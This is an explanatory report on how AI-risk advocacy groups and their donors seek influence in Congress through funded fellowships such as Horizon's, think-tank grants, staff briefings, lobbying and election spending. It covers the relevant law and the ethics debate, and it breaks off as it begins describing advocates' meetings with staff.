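# How AI-risk advocates seek influence in Washington: funded fellows, staff briefings and lobbying

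## How Congress gets advice on AI, and the groups that warn of its risks

AI-risk groups are organisations whose main concern is that advanced artificial intelligence could do catastrophic harm, by causing mass casualties or escaping human control. Many people in these groups also fear existential risk, meaning harm that threatens human survival or humanity's future. Since about 2019, the groups and their donors have tried to shape US federal policy by funding think-tank research, specialists who work in congressional offices, and meetings with congressional staff. More recently, they have also funded election campaigns.

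Observers disagree about how much AI-risk advocates' efforts to influence Congress have achieved and which of those efforts worked. The question matters now because Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027, and advocates, technical experts and even some industry leaders are urging lawmakers to act on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The accord that six technology chief executives signed with President Trump in September is voluntary, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) points out. Only Congress can pass a federal statute, so this section begins with how an idea reaches a congressional office and what happens to it there.

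### Inside a member's office

Senators and representatives leave most of the reading on AI to staffers, the employees whom Congress pays to work for a member or a committee. Members run their offices as they like, so the same title can mean different things two doors apart. In *Congressional Staff* (2025), the Congressional Research Service worked out the usual duties from 1,377 advertisements for jobs in members' offices, dating from roughly December 2014 to February 2025. It cautions that the advertisements may not represent all hiring. Four of the jobs matter most for legislation:

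| Job | Typical duties | Policy issues per person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chief of staff | Most senior adviser to the member; sets strategy and manages the offices (up to 18 full-time staff in the House) | None listed |
| Legislative director | Leads the policy team; in the House, briefs the member on all policy; in the Senate, manages 12 to 18 legislative staff and oversees vote recommendations | 1–7 (House) |
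| Legislative assistant | Drafts bills, amendments and memos; meets advocacy groups | 1–9 |
| Legislative correspondent | Answers constituents' mail, tracks legislation; usually an entry-level job | 1–8 (Senate only) |

The key staffer is the legislative assistant, who meets the advocates and then drafts the bill. AI may be one of nine subjects the assistant covers, or only part of one if it falls under a general technology portfolio.

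Interns and fellows rank below all four. An outside body pays a fellow a salary or stipend to work in an office for a fixed term. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, gives an outsider's view of this hierarchy. Orpheus worked at the Center for AI Safety, one of the AI-risk groups, and had about 50 to 70 meetings with staffers in May and June 2023, mostly with legislative assistants and correspondents and with only a few legislative directors. Orpheus ranks interns and fellows last for influence, but says they can carry real weight when a member or a legislative director trusts them as the expert on a subject. This exception matters a good deal for the argument over fellowships, and it may come up fairly often on AI, where few others in the office claim any expertise.

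### Committees, and the rest of a bill's route

An advocate who wins over one member's office gains a sponsor for a bill, but no assurance of a vote on it. A new bill goes to the committee that covers its subject, and the chair largely decides whether it gets a hearing and a markup, the session at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it forward. Most bills get neither. A majority of the House can sign a petition to force a bill to the floor despite a reluctant chair, and sponsors can try to attach their text to a larger bill that has to pass, but both routes are difficult. AI bills are even harder to advance because the commerce, science, judiciary and armed services committees each cover part of the subject.

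Committees also have their own staff. As the doctors' association AAFP explains in *Capitol Hill staff 101*, a personal-office aide answers to one member and covers a range of issues, while committee staff specialise in the committee's subjects and owe their jobs to the chair or the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. Harvard's Belfer Center, which interviewed and surveyed staffers, scientists and lobbyists for a 2019 report, found that committee aides often evaluate technical information, find outside experts and make decisions on legislation. An advocate with only an hour would usually do better to meet committee aides than personal-office aides.

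The majority party holds every committee chair, so all of them change hands in January. Democratic aides who have spent two years in the minority will then work for the members who set the agenda, and any group that stayed in touch with those aides will benefit.

Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, puts the Democrats at 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so a united Democratic caucus would need four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so the Democrats would need eleven Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. Wiblin thinks 60 Senate votes are probably within reach for an AI bill, but that overriding a veto would be "pretty hard" at current levels of concern.

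### How little expertise Congress has in house

The most quoted figure on technical expertise in Congress comes from Travis Moore, who founded TechCongress, a fellowship that places technologists there. Marginal Revolution's *American government sentences to ponder* (2018) reproduced his remark that he could find only seven people with any formal technical training among 3,500 legislative staff. Moore had an interest in the number being small, and it is eight years old. It is probably too low now, because the fellowship brings new technologists into Congress each year, as TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) describes. This year's group of 15 was its 16th, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*. Not all of them work on AI, and their specialisms range from defence technology to climate resilience. Even ten times Moore's count would be about 2 percent of the staff he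 was counting.

Congressional staffers' inexperience is better documented than their lack of technical training. Furnas and LaPira, in *Congressional Capacity Brief*, report that most staffers who manage policy portfolios have only one or two years' experience on Capitol Hill, and that about a third of legislative staffers have not served a full two-year Congress. The House budget for office staff fell by 10 percent between 2013 and 2017. Office budgets have trailed inflation since, and First Branch Forecast's *When Interns Become Infrastructure* describes a drift towards interns and other temporary labour. Offices are therefore receptive when an outside body offers them a qualified person for a year, free of charge.

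Surveys of senior staff fit this picture. Goldschmidt (2024), in *State of the Congress 2024*, found that 81 percent felt overwhelmed by the demands of the job and only 54 percent were satisfied with the knowledge and skills of congressional staff. However, only 138 people answered, 5 percent of those invited, and overwhelmed staff may have been more or less likely than others to respond. In a 2016 survey cited by the Brennan Center, only 24 percent of senior staffers were very satisfied with their access to high-quality nonpartisan expertise, but Goldschmidt found that the share on a similar question rose by 20 points between 2022 and 2023.

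Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on technology. Over 23 years the office produced some 750 reports at the request of committee chairs, until Newt Gingrich's Republicans abolished it in the 1990s as part of a drive for smaller government. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* describes this history and the office's nearest successor, a science and technology team at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. By GAO's figures, the team grew from 49 people in 2019 to a projected 175 in 2025. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but no replacement for the office.

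So staffers ask outsiders for advice. Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank on the right, told Transformer that aides come to him when their boss wants to do something on AI but has given no further direction. In 2023, Orpheus similarly found busy people who were eager for someone to explain what a large language model was.

### The ways in from outside

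AI companies willingly brief Congress, and Transformer argues that these briefings fill a gap in its expertise with messages that suit the companies. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, sets out competing views on how far Congress should rely on them. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, says AI companies should be regulated rather than write the regulations themselves. Nathan Leamer of Build American AI, an industry-friendly advocacy group, says rules written without the people who build AI will be ignorant and soon out of date. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security says government is so far behind that it often doesn't know which questions to ask, and that it needs industry's help while it builds its own expertise. AI-risk groups can appeal to this need by saying that they know the technology and don't sell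 it. They may not be neutral, though, since they arrive with strong views about the right policy.

Groups that warn of AI's risks use the same channels as everyone else to advise Congress. Think tanks publish reports, and their authors testify at hearings. Fellowships put people in congressional offices. This report uses "placement" to mean funding or training people who then work in government or think tanks. A briefing is a meeting in which an outside group explains an issue to members or their current staff. Briefings are common enough that Fong, Lowande and Rauh, in *Expertise acquisition in Congress*, could build a dataset from the records of training sessions that just three Washington nonprofits held for staff. Lobbyists ask for specific wording in bills.

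Constituents write to Congress, often because a group has given them a letter to send. Design It For Us, for example, currently has a web form, *Tell Congress*, that sends congressional leaders a demand for safety standards, embedded auditors and a power to block dangerous models.

Election spending is the newest way to influence AI policy and already the most conspicuous. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes rules it thinks would unduly constrain AI development, is spending millions across at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (October 2026). The same article reports gifts of $25 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and $50 million from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm. Opponents set up the Guardrails Alliance to counter the super PAC. In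 an October letter to candidates, a group called Guardrails Action threatened "active, mobilized opposition" to those who would not commit to safety regulation, according to Gold's *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (2026).

### What the law allows each kind of group to do

Tax and election law determine which of these channels an organisation can use. Most think tanks and research groups are 501(c)(3) charities. Their donors can deduct gifts, but the charity may not support or oppose any candidate and may lobby only as a limited part of its work. A charity that wants a clearer limit can choose a fixed cap on lobbying spending, which starts at 20 percent of the first $500,000 of its annual spending and tops out at $1 million a year. Nonpartisan research that gives a full and fair account of the facts generally doesn't count as lobbying for this purpose, even when it reaches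 a conclusion about a bill.

A 501(c)(4) advocacy group may lobby without limit to further its mission. It may also do election work, as long as that is not its main activity. Donations to it are not tax-deductible, but the group generally does not have to name its donors publicly. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. It may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.

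This is why so many groups come in pairs. A charity does the research and accepts tax-deductible donations, and a sister organisation with a similar name does the lobbying.

Registered lobbying, which is reported to Congress under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, is much narrower than trying to influence Congress in general. The Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid by a client or employer, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. Research and preparation count towards the 20 percent when the person intends the work for use in lobbying contacts. An organisation that employs a lobbyist must register once its lobbying expenses pass $16,000 in a quarter, or once it expects them to. For an outside lobbying firm, the threshold is $3,500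 in income from one client. These dollar thresholds took effect in January 2025 and are adjusted for inflation every four years.

Lobbying registration is due within 45 days, followed by quarterly reports. Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds 2025 Update* (2025), written for nonprofits, counts the 45 days from an employee's second lobbying contact. Under the Clerk's guidance, the period can start earlier, on the day the organisation hires someone to make such contacts.

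Much influence legally falls outside these rules, so lobbying totals miss most of what this field has spent its money on. An advocate whose whole operation costs $12,000 a quarter can lobby full time without registering. Testimony to a committee is not a lobbying contact, and neither is a written answer to a staffer's request for specific information. The Clerk's definition of a covered official includes anyone "functioning in the capacity of an employee" of a member or committee, which on its face includes a fellow. The law would then treat the fellow as someone whom lobbyists contact, and the grant that pays the fellow's salary would not ordinarily appear in anyone's lobbying total. Most donors don't appear in the filings either. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* explains that a registrant must identify an affiliated organisation only if it gives more than $5,000 towards lobbying in a quarter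 and also takes an active part in planning or supervising the work.

### The groups

Much of that money traces back to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. AFP starts its account of the movement with the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that someone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also make sacrifices for strangers abroad, since distance makes no moral difference. The movement took shape in the late 2000s. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched GiveWell, which rates charities by results, in 2007. Two years later, the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched a pledge to give away a tenth of one's income. The movement's main causes today are global poverty, farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, which includes risks from AI.

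Karnofsky later helped found Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. Karnofsky is married to a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, which is one reason effective altruism and the company are so often mentioned together. AFP reports that many in the Trump administration see the movement as a source of exaggerated fears about AI.

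Three think tanks took Open Philanthropy grants for work on AI, but they work on a wider range of subjects and are not AI-risk groups in the sense used here. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in 2019 with Open Philanthropy as its main funder. RAND has advised the government since the 1940s and relies largely on federal contracts for funding. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Chilukuri's employer, was founded in 2007 and works mostly on defence and foreign policy.

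The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains and pays fellows. Open Philanthropy incubated the programme and gave almost $3 million for its first class in 2022, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Horizon says it takes no policy positions and accepts no money from donors who want particular policy outcomes from the fellowship.

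The rest are advocates, and they differ a lot in what they ask for. The Center for AI Safety is a San Francisco research charity that Dan Hendrycks co-founded in 2022. It relied heavily on funding from Open Philanthropy in its early years, and it lobbies through a sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, started around the end of 2023. Sneha Revanur founded Encode as a youth group in 2020, while she was still at school. The Future of Life Institute dates from 2014 and received a very large cryptocurrency gift from Vitalik Buterin in 2021, so it depends less than most on annual fundraising.

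The Action Fund, ARI, Encode and the Future of Life Institute signed a letter to the Senate's leaders on 16 September (ARI, 2026). They asked for mandatory government standards, independent audits, and no preemption, meaning that federal law should not override state laws that go further. Common Cause, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies also signed, so the coalition by then reached well beyond effective altruism.

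Other groups want more than standards. The Center for AI Policy, which started in 2023, drafted a licensing bill and closed in 2025 after its money ran out. ControlAI, which began in Britain in 2023, campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, was once a research group with large grants from Open Philanthropy. It now argues for an international treaty to halt the most advanced AI development. PauseAI US, the American branch of a protest movement that Joep Meindertsma began in the Netherlands in 2023, organises demonstrations and gets volunteers to press their own representatives for a pause. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) names the defunct center's bill, ControlAI's draft and MIRI's treaty as rival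 options for when Congress wants something ambitious.

Observers explain these groups' influence in three ways. Some say donors paid for researchers in think tanks and fellows in government, who then shaped policy from the inside. Others say advocates changed the minds of members and staffers already in Congress by explaining the danger to them. Still others say expertise and good meetings have very little effect by themselves, and that Congress paid attention only where voters and campaign money supported the message.

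## The case that influence came from paying for people

In October 2023, Politico published an investigation by Brendan Bordelon that people still cite in arguments about placement. It reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, through the Horizon Institute. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summarised the findings for Fortune. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on for AI legislation, each had one of these fellows. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing for AI developers, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments, and on the House Science and Senate Commerce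 committees.

The Horizon fellows with Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young worked on AI or on "a closely related issue", which was biosecurity, the prevention of dangerous outbreaks. The three offices may therefore not all have had a fellow working on AI, though the two subjects overlap, since one common fear is that AI could help someone make a pathogen. Horizon's first two classes had about 35 people in total, mostly with backgrounds in AI or biotechnology.

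The sums spent are better evidence that influence came from paying for people than the number of people placed is. Besides the nearly $3 million for the first class of fellows, Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million and later another $42 million, gave RAND $5.5 million and $10 million, and also funded CNAS. The four grants to CSET and RAND total $112.5 million, more than thirty times the cost of that first class, so the think tanks are the first place to look for evidence that donors bought influence this way.

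Some of the same people have also held positions at several of these institutions. Jason Matheny founded CSET, later ran RAND and at one point sat on Horizon's advisory board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon's co-founder and director, Remco Zwetsloot, and its senior director for programmes had both worked at CSET. In October 2023, Matheny told an internal RAND meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action that the White House was about to take.

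A staffer with a question about AI that autumn might have asked the Horizon fellow at the next desk, read a CSET report and called RAND, and all three answers would have come from people whose work the same donor supported. If a donor picks institutions that take a danger seriously, and those institutions hire people who take it seriously, offices short of expertise will hear a lot about that danger. This version of the account is hard to dismiss because it doesn't require anyone to have given instructions or behaved badly.

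Chip exports are the best place to look for a policy result. Many effective altruists want tight limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. The Washington Examiner found Horizon profiles of two fellows who had worked on export controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers the controls. Both got offers to continue in government. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a fellow while his office and Senator Elizabeth Warren's drafted letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. Senators then added it to their version of the annual defence bill.

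Banks's office did not reply when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. But Banks had been a China hawk for years, and an office that already cared about China and chips would be among the most likely to want a fellow who understood them. National security hawks back the same controls for reasons unrelated to effective altruism. Congress also left the GAIN AI Act out of the defence act it finally passed. Matheny was telling his own staff how much their work mattered when he made his remark, and most chief executives overstate things a little on such occasions.

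### How a Horizon fellowship works

Horizon starts looking for people well before they apply. Harvard University (2026) advertised a workshop that Horizon runs with the Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond's think tank. Participants meet officials, congressional aides and think-tank staff, and the organisers pay for travel and accommodation. The previous year's workshop brought 42 people to Washington for three days, and nearly 90 percent of them said afterwards that they were more excited about a policy career. Horizon also has a Career Accelerator, which began in April 2025 and had 45 participants in its second cohort. In a job advertisement on Mediabistro, Horizon says it wants to reach 100 to 150 people and give out more than $1 million in career grants each year.

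University careers offices pass the Horizon Fellowship's announcement on to students. Effective altruism's opportunities board also shared it, listing *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic risks".

Horizon described the steps for its next class in an announcement that appears in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026):

1. Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews, supply references and do a short paid work test. They need expertise in a technology, but no policy experience.
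2. From January to March, those who get in train part-time and remotely while keeping their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and how to write a memo, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting policy people.
3. In April and May, they approach the offices, agencies or think tanks that interest them. Horizon makes introductions and coaches them for interviews, and the host decides whether to make an offer. Horizon says most fellows get several offers and nearly all find a place.
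4. They usually start in the summer. The term is a year for most fellows, who can seek a second, and six months for junior ones.

Horizon's base salary for 2027 is $130,000 for a fellow and $78,000 for a junior fellow, plus $17,000 in place of benefits and smaller sums for training and moving. In 2023, the base salaries were $105,000 and $70,000. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that year that he didn't want to pay so much that he attracted people who would never work for a government salary. Horizon has since added a senior grade at $190,000 or more, which may be hard to reconcile with that aim. The senior grade is for people with about twelve or more years' experience who would lead projects or advise senior decision-makers.

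Horizon says the host organisation fully directs a fellow's work, and Zwetsloot described his staff's contact with fellows as occasional catch-ups about careers and support.

A congressional fellow can do nearly anything a staffer can. The American Political Science Association, which runs an older congressional fellowship, tells applicants to expect a full-time role much like a staffer's. Fellows can draft a bill, a letter or questions for a hearing if their supervisor asks, although a member has to put their name to the result. They may also work on subjects they didn't choose. A chemical engineering student on a fellowship in Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office helped with defence and foreign policy, according to the American Nuclear Society's *2025 Congressional Fellows reflect on their terms*.

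Fellows take different paths into policy work. Charlie Mlcek went from college to the House Energy and Commerce Committee as an AI policy fellow in 2025. He was the first person to receive the congressional fellowship directly after an undergraduate degree, according to Washington and Lee University's *W&L Outcomes*. Under the rules for 2027, junior fellows can go only to think tanks. Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O’Neil (’25) Enters the Policy World* describes a biosecurity specialist who planned to start at the Council on Strategic Risks, a think tank, and then move to the executive branch.

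The case for influence through placement depends more on the jobs fellows take afterward than on the fellowship itself, which lasts only a year, part of it spent learning their way around. Horizon says over 90 percent of its alumni have gone on to full-time roles in policy and government, including at the State Department and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. Because "policy" can include think tanks, that figure doesn't show how many stayed in Congress, or even in government. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends Horizon to donors, says it is too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. Every fellow interviewed for it said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, but people who apply for such a fellowship were already leaning that way.

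This approach rests on the theory that good people are scarcer than good ideas. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, whom Schneider interviewed alongside Zwetsloot in *Doing Big Things in Policy*, said "We're always talent-blocked." Schneider's summary includes the advice that successful policymakers work backwards from outcomes, and that immersion and coalition-building matter more than technical brilliance. This is probably sound career advice, but it is somewhat at odds with the description of fellows as neutral suppliers of technical knowledge.

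### The law on outside pay

Politico cited the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the legal basis for these arrangements, and Lazzaro and the Washington Examiner repeated that it covers fellows in Congress. The act does cover fellows in federal agencies, which may take on someone from a state or local government, a university or a qualifying nonprofit, normally for up to two years. The outside employer may keep paying their salary.

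The act is a poor fit for Congress. Its definition of a federal agency covers the executive departments and several bodies that serve Congress, including the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the since-abolished Office of Technology Assessment. It does not list members' offices or committees. The Office of Personnel Management can add "similar agencies" in the legislative branch, but a senator's office is not very similar to the bodies listed.

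Congress has its own rules for fellows. Under House ethics guidance, offices should not give a fellow duties that would benefit the sponsoring organisation, directly or indirectly, beyond broadening the fellow's knowledge. Senate Rule 41 requires a fellow who works full time for more than 90 days in a year to agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct, and the supervisor must report the source of the outside pay to the ethics committee. Fellows in agencies are subject to the criminal conflict-of-interest law, which bars federal employees from acting on matters that affect their own finances or those of an outside employer.

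All of these rules work best against sponsors who stand to make money, and are much harder to apply to those who want a policy because they think it will prevent a disaster. Some senators have wanted more scrutiny. A Senate Commerce Committee text of a 2024 AI innovation bill had a section headed "Certifications and audits of temporary fellows", but the bill did not become law.

### Whose interests the fellows serve

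Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight work at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thinks it is improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest. In the Washington Examiner, he says the AI industry is inserting its staffers into Congress, potentially to write the rules for its own field, and calls this "a conflict of interest."

This is about half right as a description of Horizon. Open Philanthropy was a charitable funder, not an AI company, but it had ties to AI companies. It committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, to which Karnofsky has a family tie. Blumenthal's fellow had also just left OpenAI.

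Horizon says that it doesn't take policy positions, accept money from donors who want particular outcomes, or screen applicants for ideology, and that it leaves fellows' work to their hosts. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, stressed that the two organizations are separate, in remarks that The New American, a right-wing magazine, took from Politico's story. He said Horizon's founders worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up a legal entity and pay fellows themselves, and that the funder had no say in choosing, training or placing anyone. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows' views range widely, and some have published essays attacking apocalyptic arguments about AI.

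Most of that is probably true, but it doesn't answer the stronger form of the objection, which is that Horizon has no need to screen for belief if applicants select themselves. Someone who finds the opening on a list of ways to reduce global catastrophic risk, and gives up a better-paid job for a year of AI policy, is more likely than most people to think the risk is serious. University careers offices and workshops with a think tank on the right will bring in a broader group. An anonymous survey of fellows' opinions before and after their terms would be better evidence than further assurances.

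If Congress applied Stretton's principle strictly, it would also lose many uncontroversial fellowships. The American Nuclear Society pays for fellows in Senate offices, and two of its past fellows worked on the ADVANCE Act, the 2024 law meant to speed up reactor licensing. The society has an interest in reactors, but few people object, perhaps because its name makes that interest obvious.

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who has chaired the board of the House's independent ethics office, objected in Politico's story to the hidden source of Horizon's funding. Open Philanthropy can fairly answer that it published its grants, and Zwetsloot discussed the money openly with The Chronicle of Philanthropy a month later. But a visitor to a senator's office would see a fellow as one of the senator's staff, and the fellow's supervisor would presumably report Horizon to the ethics committee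 as the source of pay, not Horizon's funders.

Skaggs's objection is stronger when applied to donors other than Open Philanthropy. Tax filings record $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 11 grant-makers between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The largest, $11.8 million, came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. The next two were $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $6.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both run donor-advised funds, in which an individual recommends a grant but the filing names the sponsoring charity. So nearly half of the recorded money came through organisations whose filings don't identify who recommended each grant.

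Horizon has named some of its other supporters, such as the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. It could ask the rest for permission to name them too.

### Which AI problems get the attention

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that talk of future catastrophe was drawing Washington's attention away from harm that AI already does, for instance when a biased system helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Venkatasubramanian also questioned the strength of the evidence for the catastrophic claims.

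The Chronicle of Philanthropy raised a version of this argument with Zwetsloot. He said that fellows and hosts set their own agenda, and gave examples that had little to do with human extinction: auditing AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa, and a fellow who helped to run the health department's free Covid test and mask programme. The examples show that fellows do other work, but not how much, because Zwetsloot directs the fellowship programme and chose them himself. A count of fellows' projects by subject would be better evidence.

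Nor does a fellow simply take time away from other subjects, since the office gains an extra worker and gives up only desk space. Attention is scarcer among committees and senators, because a committee can hold only so many hearings and a senator will put serious effort into only one or two AI bills. Raji and Venkatasubramanian are right to worry if fellows steer those choices towards catastrophic risk, but that depends on how much influence fellows have.

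In the passage that The New American quotes, Raji also argues that only a subset of companies could cope with a licensing regime, so licensing "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". On this view, the leading firms could be quite content with the policies of the people who fear AI most. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked for licensing in May 2023, before the Senate subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired.

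That hearing supports Raji's case about licensing but weakens the case that influence came from placing fellows. Blumenthal had heard the idea in public from the most famous person in the industry, so he didn't need a fellow to suggest it. Asked about former company employees, Zwetsloot said that having worked for a big AI firm doesn't make someone a supporter of it, and that some are quite critical because of what they saw there. That is reasonable, but it doesn't address the economic point that a licence can keep small firms out whatever its supporters intended. However, OpenAI's president is now a major donor to a super PAC that fights rules on AI, which is odd if such rules would mainly protect OpenAI.

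### Fellows whom AI companies help to pay for

Stretton's complaint about the industry fits the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) better than it fits Horizon. AAAS set up a "rapid response cohort" of AI fellows in Congress with substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia, according to its own account in a news report that a user posted on the forum belfry.rip. AAAS stands between the companies and the fellows, much as Horizon stands between its donors and its fellows, but the AAAS donors have a direct financial interest because all five sell products that the fellows' offices might regulate.

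The person who posted the report was pleased about it, arguing that people who don't know what TikTok is shouldn't write the rules without help. Many offices that take fellows probably reason the same way.

TechCongress, Travis Moore's programme, is older and larger than Horizon. It had placed 140 technologists by February, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). Moore copied the design from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's fellowship, which sends health professionals to Capitol Hill for a year, so the model long predates concern with AI. His fellows serve only in Congress, for about a year, while Horizon also places fellows in agencies and think tanks, for up to two years. About two-thirds of TechCongress graduates have moved into public service or nonprofits.

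TechCongress fellows have done substantial legislative work. Victoria Houed hoped to work on consumer protection in 2019 and joined the office of the Speaker of the House, where she worked on a broadband bill and helped to write an antitrust report on digital markets. She concluded from her year there that seniority, leadership posts and committee seats "matter more than whether or not you have good ideas". She later worked on AI policy at the Commerce Department. Lars Erik Schonander had briefed congressional staff for the Foundation for American Innovation, but felt odd recommending policy without having worked in Congress. He took a fellowship with the Senate Small Business Committee and helped to draft proposals to renew a multibillion-dollar research programme.

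Other organisations have copied or adapted the method. Transformer reports that the Foundation for American Innovation trains conservative staff who are already in government. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) introduced a group of fellows who will work on how government evaluates frontier models, among other things. The simplest version of the placement account holds that outside money for people buys influence. Technology companies, conservatives and engineers have also paid for people, however, and this version doesn't explain why AI-risk donors got more for their money.

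Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks privately funded fellowships do more good than harm, especially when the fellows stay in government. But he asked Transformer why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise when it could "just hire it itself". Zwetsloot largely agrees, and said in 2023 that fellowships alone were not a long-term solution and that government needed its own permanent expertise. If Congress hired that expertise itself, most of the objections to Horizon would no longer apply.

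### Horizon in 2026, and the attacks on effective altruism

Horizon is now much larger than when Bordelon described it. It says it has more than 100 fellows and alumni, up from about 35 in its first two classes. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, as well as others in the White House and the Defense and Commerce departments. The Heritage Foundation, a think tank far removed from effective altruism, has also recruited Horizon fellows. This year, Horizon advertised a rapid-response fellowship that places experienced professionals in executive branch offices as soon as possible.

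Horizon's finances have also grown, although it is still a modest organisation by Washington standards. The published figures are hard to compare. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit. Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists expenses of $4.2 million for 2023, with 11 employees and $11.9 million in assets. Granted AI's *Horizon Institute For Public Service* lists revenue of $13.1 million and assets of $20 million but gives no year.

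The connection to effective altruism has become more of a liability. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in mid-September, as industry leaders were warning loudly about AI, the Department of War posted the words "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to bully the military. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called its ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". A 2024 survey found that 70 percent of the movement's members leaned left, which makes it an easy target for Republicans.

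Forlini sees the campaign as an attempt to discredit worry about AI before it leads to legislation. So far the campaign doesn't seem to be working on the public. In a recent Politico poll, 63 percent of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The attacks are also poor evidence that the network is powerful, because officials who want to avoid regulation have a strong incentive to blame a small and unpopular movement for demands that many different groups now make.

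They do show a drawback of building influence through people. A think-tank report can be judged on its argument, but anyone who dislikes a fellow's advice can point to who paid the fellow's salary. Fellows in Republican offices and in the administration are the most exposed. The Washington Examiner counted more Horizon people with congressional Republicans than with Democrats, and in July Horizon still listed the Department of War among the places where its alumni had found jobs. The administration's disapproval will matter less on congressional committees once Democrats chair them.

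## The case that influence came from persuading staff already in place

On the second account, AI-risk advocates gained what influence they have by explaining the danger to people who already worked in Congress. They didn't have to fund a salary or find a recruit whom an office would accept. An advocate wrote to a staffer, got a meeting of about half an hour, and tried to make the staffer worried about the danger and preferably to hand over a draft bill.

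Congress doesn't publish visitor logs, so most of what outsiders know about these meetings comes from the advocates. The Center for AI Safety's envoy, the Center for AI Policy and ControlAI have described their meetings in useful detail. But they were judging their own work, and ControlAI published most of its figures while asking donors for money.

### A cold email in 2023

Orpheus had done little policy work before he went to Washington for the Center for AI Safety in May 2023. He had been helping the center respond to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that had asked for comments on AI accountability. He wanted to know what policymakers would think of his ideas for overseeing frontier models. Before going, he consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance. Most thought talking to policymakers was important and neglected,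 several urged him to go, and one fairly prominent person told him not to. According to Orpheus and hath, the vast majority of the people he asked had never talked to a congressional staffer.

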